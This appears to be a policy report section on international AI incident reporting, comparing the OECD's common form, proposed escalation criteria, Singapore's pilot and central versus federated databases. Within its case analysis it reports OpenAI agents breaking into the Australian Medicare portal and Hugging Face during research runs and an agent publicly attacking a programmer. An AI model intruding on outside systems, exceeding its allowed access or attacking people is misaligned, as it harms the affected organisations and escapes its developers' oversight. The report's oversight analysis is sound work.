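Countries that shared a single office for forwarding warnings would have to agree on what a report contains, which events require an international warning, and how to exchange the information safely. The OECD has designed a common form, a group of researchers has proposed criteria for when to warn other countries, and Singapore has suggested a trial exchange.

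### A common form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's 29-field form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal that lists product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to cover other useful details.

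The OECD's form has only seven mandatory fields: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. This makes the form easier for outsiders to use, such as a nurse who knows that a program misread a scan but not whose model it runs on. But a foreign official could receive a report that meets the minimum and still not know where the event happened or which product to switch off. The OECD lets countries make more fields mandatory, and they would need to do so for cross-border warnings.

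The form also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, and those steps could amount to instructions for an attack. It has no field for who may see the report. Countries could add one that uses the Traffic Light Protocol labels computer emergency response teams already use.

The OECD separately runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents and hazards from news reports. The monitor contains only what journalists have found out, whereas the form can collect what companies, victims and officials know. The monitor could not have listed the Medicare breach before the press reported it in September. Databases of this kind also depend on English-language media, so they miss more incidents in some countries than in others (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). The OECD planned to let people submit reports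 to the monitor using the new form, which would reduce both problems.

The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, approved the form in December 2024. The OECD encouraged national authorities to test it but cannot require them to. Perset and colleagues named no country that had agreed to use it. They argued that countries should align their reporting before they build their own systems, because aligning them afterwards would be costly.

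In February 2026, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Those reports describe how organisations manage risk in general, not particular incidents, so the figure is not evidence that they have adopted a shared incident reporting system.

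### A common trigger

Once a form is completed, an official must still decide whether to warn other countries. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for that decision, chosen from 27 candidates. The official works through them in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should mobilise a joint response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

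| Criterion | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? | Escalate at once |
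| 4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
| 5. Has it done severe or catastrophic harm? | Escalate |
| 6. Must countries cooperate to contain it or respond to its spread? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries? | Escalate |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert; otherwise discard |

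The third criterion applies even if no harm has occurred. Similarly, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to report a single case of smallpox or SARS without first judging how serious the outbreak is. A developer that loses a model's weights may never learn what the thief did with them, so requiring confirmed harm could delay reporting for too long.

The fourth criterion covers harm that looks minor when each incident is considered alone. Officials would group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they occurred within about 30 days of each other. The limit would be about 60 days for similar uses of AI and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.

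Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. This avoids the problem that police face under the cybercrime treaties. A country could receive a warning about an intrusion while investigators were still working out whether a spy or a runaway AI agent was behind it.

The sixth criterion is too broad because it escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries, however small the harm. A shopping chatbot that overcharged one customer in France and another in Belgium would qualify. Adding a minimum severity would fix this.

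### Tests on ten incidents

The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents and on variations of them.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The espionage campaign that used Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
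| Discard | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; Israeli military targeting systems; the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

Grouping matters for the deepfakes because a single image might rate two or three on the five-point severity scale, but together the images did enough harm to justify an international response. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 an hour. The researchers give inconsistent reasons for escalating the case. In one passage they attribute the escalation to the images' combined severity. In another they put that severity at only level three and attribute the escalation to the harm crossing borders. They acknowledge that the scale works badly for psychological harm and makes no allowance for child victims.

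The treatment of military systems is also inconsistent. The criteria exclude no field of activity, yet the test discarded the Israeli case because it was military. Gomez and Machado's shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also gives military use as an example of something out of scope. Governments would have to settle whether military incidents count before using the criteria, since many would refuse to report them.

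The criteria excluded the Tumbler Ridge case because the researchers regarded ChatGPT as a possible means of detecting the attacker, not a cause of the attack. Canada would therefore need a separate channel for the kind of warning it wanted from OpenAI. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers cite the case to show the danger of waiting for confirmed harm.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results. They accept that other assessors might have decided differently and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

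### The Medicare breach on three dates

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal happened two months after the researchers finished their paper, so they could not have designed the criteria to fit it. The breach also shows how the answers depend on who gives them. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

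The first table uses the main OECD fields. OpenAI has not published its August record, so the first column assumes that OpenAI had already found most of what it reported four weeks later.

| OECD field | OpenAI, 12 August | The email, 10 September | The public, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI was involved (mandatory) | Direct cause | Direct cause | Direct cause |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Records of the agent's run | Offered | No logs released |
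| Severity (mandatory) | Hazard or incident | Not graded | No agreed grade |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | No obvious fit | None reported | Under investigation |
| Country (optional) | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| Name of the AI system (optional) | Known | "An OpenAI model" | "An OpenAI model" |

OpenAI could have filled in all seven mandatory fields in August, so the lack of a common form did not cause its delay. But a form might have helped the people who received the report. The five-paragraph email named the affected statistics page, according to Bot Mutiny, but Services Australia treated it as a routine report of a flaw. If OpenAI had been required to choose between "hazard" and "incident", Services Australia's staff might have realised sooner that someone had already used the flaw.

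Some answers also changed after the announcement. On 25 September, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code had directed its statistics service to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have followed the site's own directions, in which case the form should also list human error as a cause. But in its email, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the agent had also made the server run instructions and created a file on it. A shared system would need to let each side correct its report and send the correction to everyone who received the original.

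The next table applies the eight criteria. It treats the breach and the attack on Hugging Face as part of a pattern, because both times OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during research runs, less than 30 days apart.

| Criterion | OpenAI, 12 August | Services Australia, with only the email | The public, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
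| 3. Immediate trigger? | No, if the run had ended | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Yes | Only if staff thought of Hugging Face | Yes |
| 5. Severe harm? | No | No | No |
| 6. International cooperation needed? | Yes, if a break-in counts as harm | Probably not | Yes |
| 7. Irreversible harm abroad? | No | No | No |
| 8. Serious near miss? | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
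| **Outcome** | **Alert, or escalate** | **Discard, or alert** | **Escalate** |

On 12 August OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into systems in two countries. It is debatable whether this caused harm in both, because unauthorised access does not clearly fit any of the researchers' ten categories of harm. If it does not count as harm, the breach would still merit an alert as a near miss, because an intruder who could run commands on a health agency's server might have done much worse. The researchers gave the exposed Moltbook database an alert for the same reason.

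The case for a warning under the criteria would have been weakest when the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, so an official might reasonably have concluded that the breach could never have become severe. The case was strongest by 24 September, when Australia was spending public money on an investigation, which is at least a minor financial harm. But a warning was least useful by then, because everyone could see the connection with Hugging Face.

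The result also depends on how officials read the third criterion. The table assumes it concerns OpenAI's control of the agent on the date of the assessment. But in June OpenAI did not know what the agent was doing and could not have intervened. Elsewhere the researchers describe the trigger as a system that has evaded its developer's control, which would mean escalating the breach immediately on any of the three dates.

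The order of the questions under the sixth criterion is a more serious problem. Officials must find that the harm is still spreading before they ask whether someone in another country must act to contain the incident. In the Medicare case, someone abroad plainly did have to act, because only the Australians could repair their own server. But officials would have skipped the question once the agent had stopped, even though anyone else who found the flaw could still have used it. Asking that question first would have produced at least an alert on 12 August, without any argument about categories of harm.

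Better criteria would still have left the decision to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could apply them in August. Gomez and colleagues describe this as "detection asymmetry", in which developers are usually the first to see a problem and have the least incentive to report it. They see this as a reason for mandatory reporting but leave open which institution should receive an alert, so OpenAI would still have had to decide whom to contact in Australia.

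### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed collecting incident reports from people other than developers. He presented the idea on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including those that caused no harm or that no law requires them to report. Participating countries would first agree on incident categories and the details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. They would decide whether a larger arrangement was workable only after a trial.

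Suppose an AI agent at a bank in Singapore is about to send a company's payroll to the wrong accounts, and a clerk stops it. The bank has lost nothing and may have no duty to tell anyone. Under the pilot, it could report the near miss, and a bank in Oslo using the same agent could add a check before the next payday. The developer might never have known about it, because the Singapore bank runs the agent on its own systems.

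Users' reports would have been more useful for one of OpenAI's breaches than for the other. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and could have warned other platforms through a system that accepts users' reports. Services Australia did not notice the other breach, so it would have had nothing to report. Wong presents users' reports as an addition to developers' disclosures, and the two breaches support that.

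Nobody has yet agreed to run the pilot. Finland and Norway said in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would meet to consider how to make AI safer. They gave no timetable and did not say that they had accepted Wong's proposal.

Norway has several opportunities to advance a shared reporting system. It will make the safety of advanced AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway and Britain also agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The Nordic and Baltic countries would be a sensible group for a first trial because they already cooperate closely and are small enough to need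 one another's reports.

### Political commitments

From September through November 2026, leaders made several broader promises and proposals, none of which legally obliges anyone to report an incident.

| Initiative | Who supports it | What it offers on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents |
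| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Signatories will share alerts about serious incidents |
| UN secretary-general's appeal, 23 November | Addressed to all countries | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain, which will propose it to the G20 | Disclosure of risks and incidents |

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its early supporters included leaders from Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Wong also endorsed it. The appeal asks UN members to consider creating an international institution, so Wong's pilot could be a small first test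 of one.

The Paris Call is the only one of the four that AI companies have signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). France and Canada also signed, while the United States and China did not. Finland joined too, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The text, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), is a political declaration and sets no deadline for an alert. OpenAI could therefore have waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and still argued that it had kept such a promise.

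The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants independent oversight to back up his proposed framework, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Only governments can agree to a treaty, and they are unlikely to reach a binding agreement within a year. The UN convention on cybercrime was adopted five years after the resolution that began its negotiations, and it is still not in force.

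Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek support for the Manchester Compact, described in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would also cover human oversight and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two countries missing from the Paris Call. But the G20 usually works by consensus, so either country could try to weaken the text.

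An older body could help with the technical work. In November 2024 governments launched a network of AI safety institutes with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members mainly compare methods of testing models, and joining did not oblige them to exchange incident reports. But they have the expertise to judge whether a failure in one model might recur in another. The network could have helped Australia in August only if OpenAI had told the American institute and the institute had passed the warning on.

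These initiatives overlap, and a small country that joined them all could end up sending the same report to several places on different forms. Their supporters could avoid this by adopting a single form, such as the OECD's, before each group designs its own.

### One database or many linked ones

Wong left open how participants would store and exchange reports. In a central system, every country would send its reports to one international office. In a federated system, each country would keep its own records in a common format and share them with the others directly.

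Suppose an AI agent that schedules surgery deletes a hospital's waiting list in Uruguay, and a month later another company's agent does the same in Malaysia. Analysts at a central office would have both reports and could notice the resemblance. In a federated system, someone in Malaysia would see the Uruguayan report only if they searched Uruguay's records or Uruguay had sent a copy. Gomez and colleagues think only a central body with data from many developers could reliably find such patterns.

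| | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Everyone must trust one office and the country whose laws govern it | Each country can decide what to send to whom |
| Security | One break-in could expose everything | A break-in exposes less, but there are more offices to attack |
| Finding patterns | Analysts can compare all reports | Depends on searches and copies |
| If a member leaves | It may lose access at once; if it paid for the office, the office may close | The others keep exchanging reports, without its new ones |

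A shared reporting system is vulnerable if it depends on one host. FIRST, the forum for incident response teams, had to suspend Huawei because the forum was subject to American law. The CVE catalogue of software flaws nearly lost its funding because it relied on a single government. The GCVE catalogue is federated, so it does not depend on one host.

A federated system can still divide along political lines. If half the members stopped sending reports to the other half, the network would keep running but carry fewer warnings. A federated system also requires more of poor countries, each of which would need secure computers and trained staff, whereas a small ministry could work with a central office using one official and a telephone.

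Countries could combine the two. A central office could keep an index with a short entry for each incident, giving the kind of system, what went wrong and whom to contact, while the country that reported it kept the details. Europol's "hit/no-hit" searches work similarly. The Malaysian official would find the Uruguayan entry and ask for the full report. A thief who broke into the office would learn that the hospital had had a problem but not how to cause another. If several members kept copies of the index, it would survive if the office closed. But short entries would make some patterns harder to find, and Uruguay might take days to answer.

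### Objections and replies

Many leading AI developers are based in the United States, whose government opposes global rules for AI. A system without American participation might never receive the most important reports.

Supporters can reply that exchanging warnings is different from regulating AI. Singapore's pilot would be voluntary and would not tell any country how to license or test a model. The United States already accepts a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents and has agreed to set up an AI incident channel with China. American companies can take part without their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when they signed the Paris Call. These replies answer the objection to global rules but do not give the American government a reason to join. It might see a reason to if other countries' reports regularly helped American hospitals and banks.

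Critics of voluntary systems expect the companies with the most to hide not to take part. In nearly all of their ten cases, Gomez and colleagues lacked data they needed, most often records held by developers, such as conversation logs and internal safety assessments. They doubt that companies would hand these over without a legal obligation. Wong would address this by also collecting reports from users. That would work for failures users can see, but not for an intrusion like the one at Services Australia.

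Wong said that any exchange should respect legitimate commercial and security concerns, but too much confidentiality could leave reports too vague to help anyone. For example, a hospital needs to know which product failed, but the developer may regard that as the most damaging detail to share.

It may also be too early to build such a system. Gomez and colleagues found that their own criteria depend on definitions and data that do not exist yet, and warned that a framework built without them would look complete but be unusable. The OECD worries that countries that wait will build incompatible systems and have to pay to change them. A small trial would address both concerns if the participants agreed on definitions first, as Wong suggests. They could begin with a few easily recognised kinds of event, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission, and add psychological harm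 or disinformation once they had worked out how to measure it.
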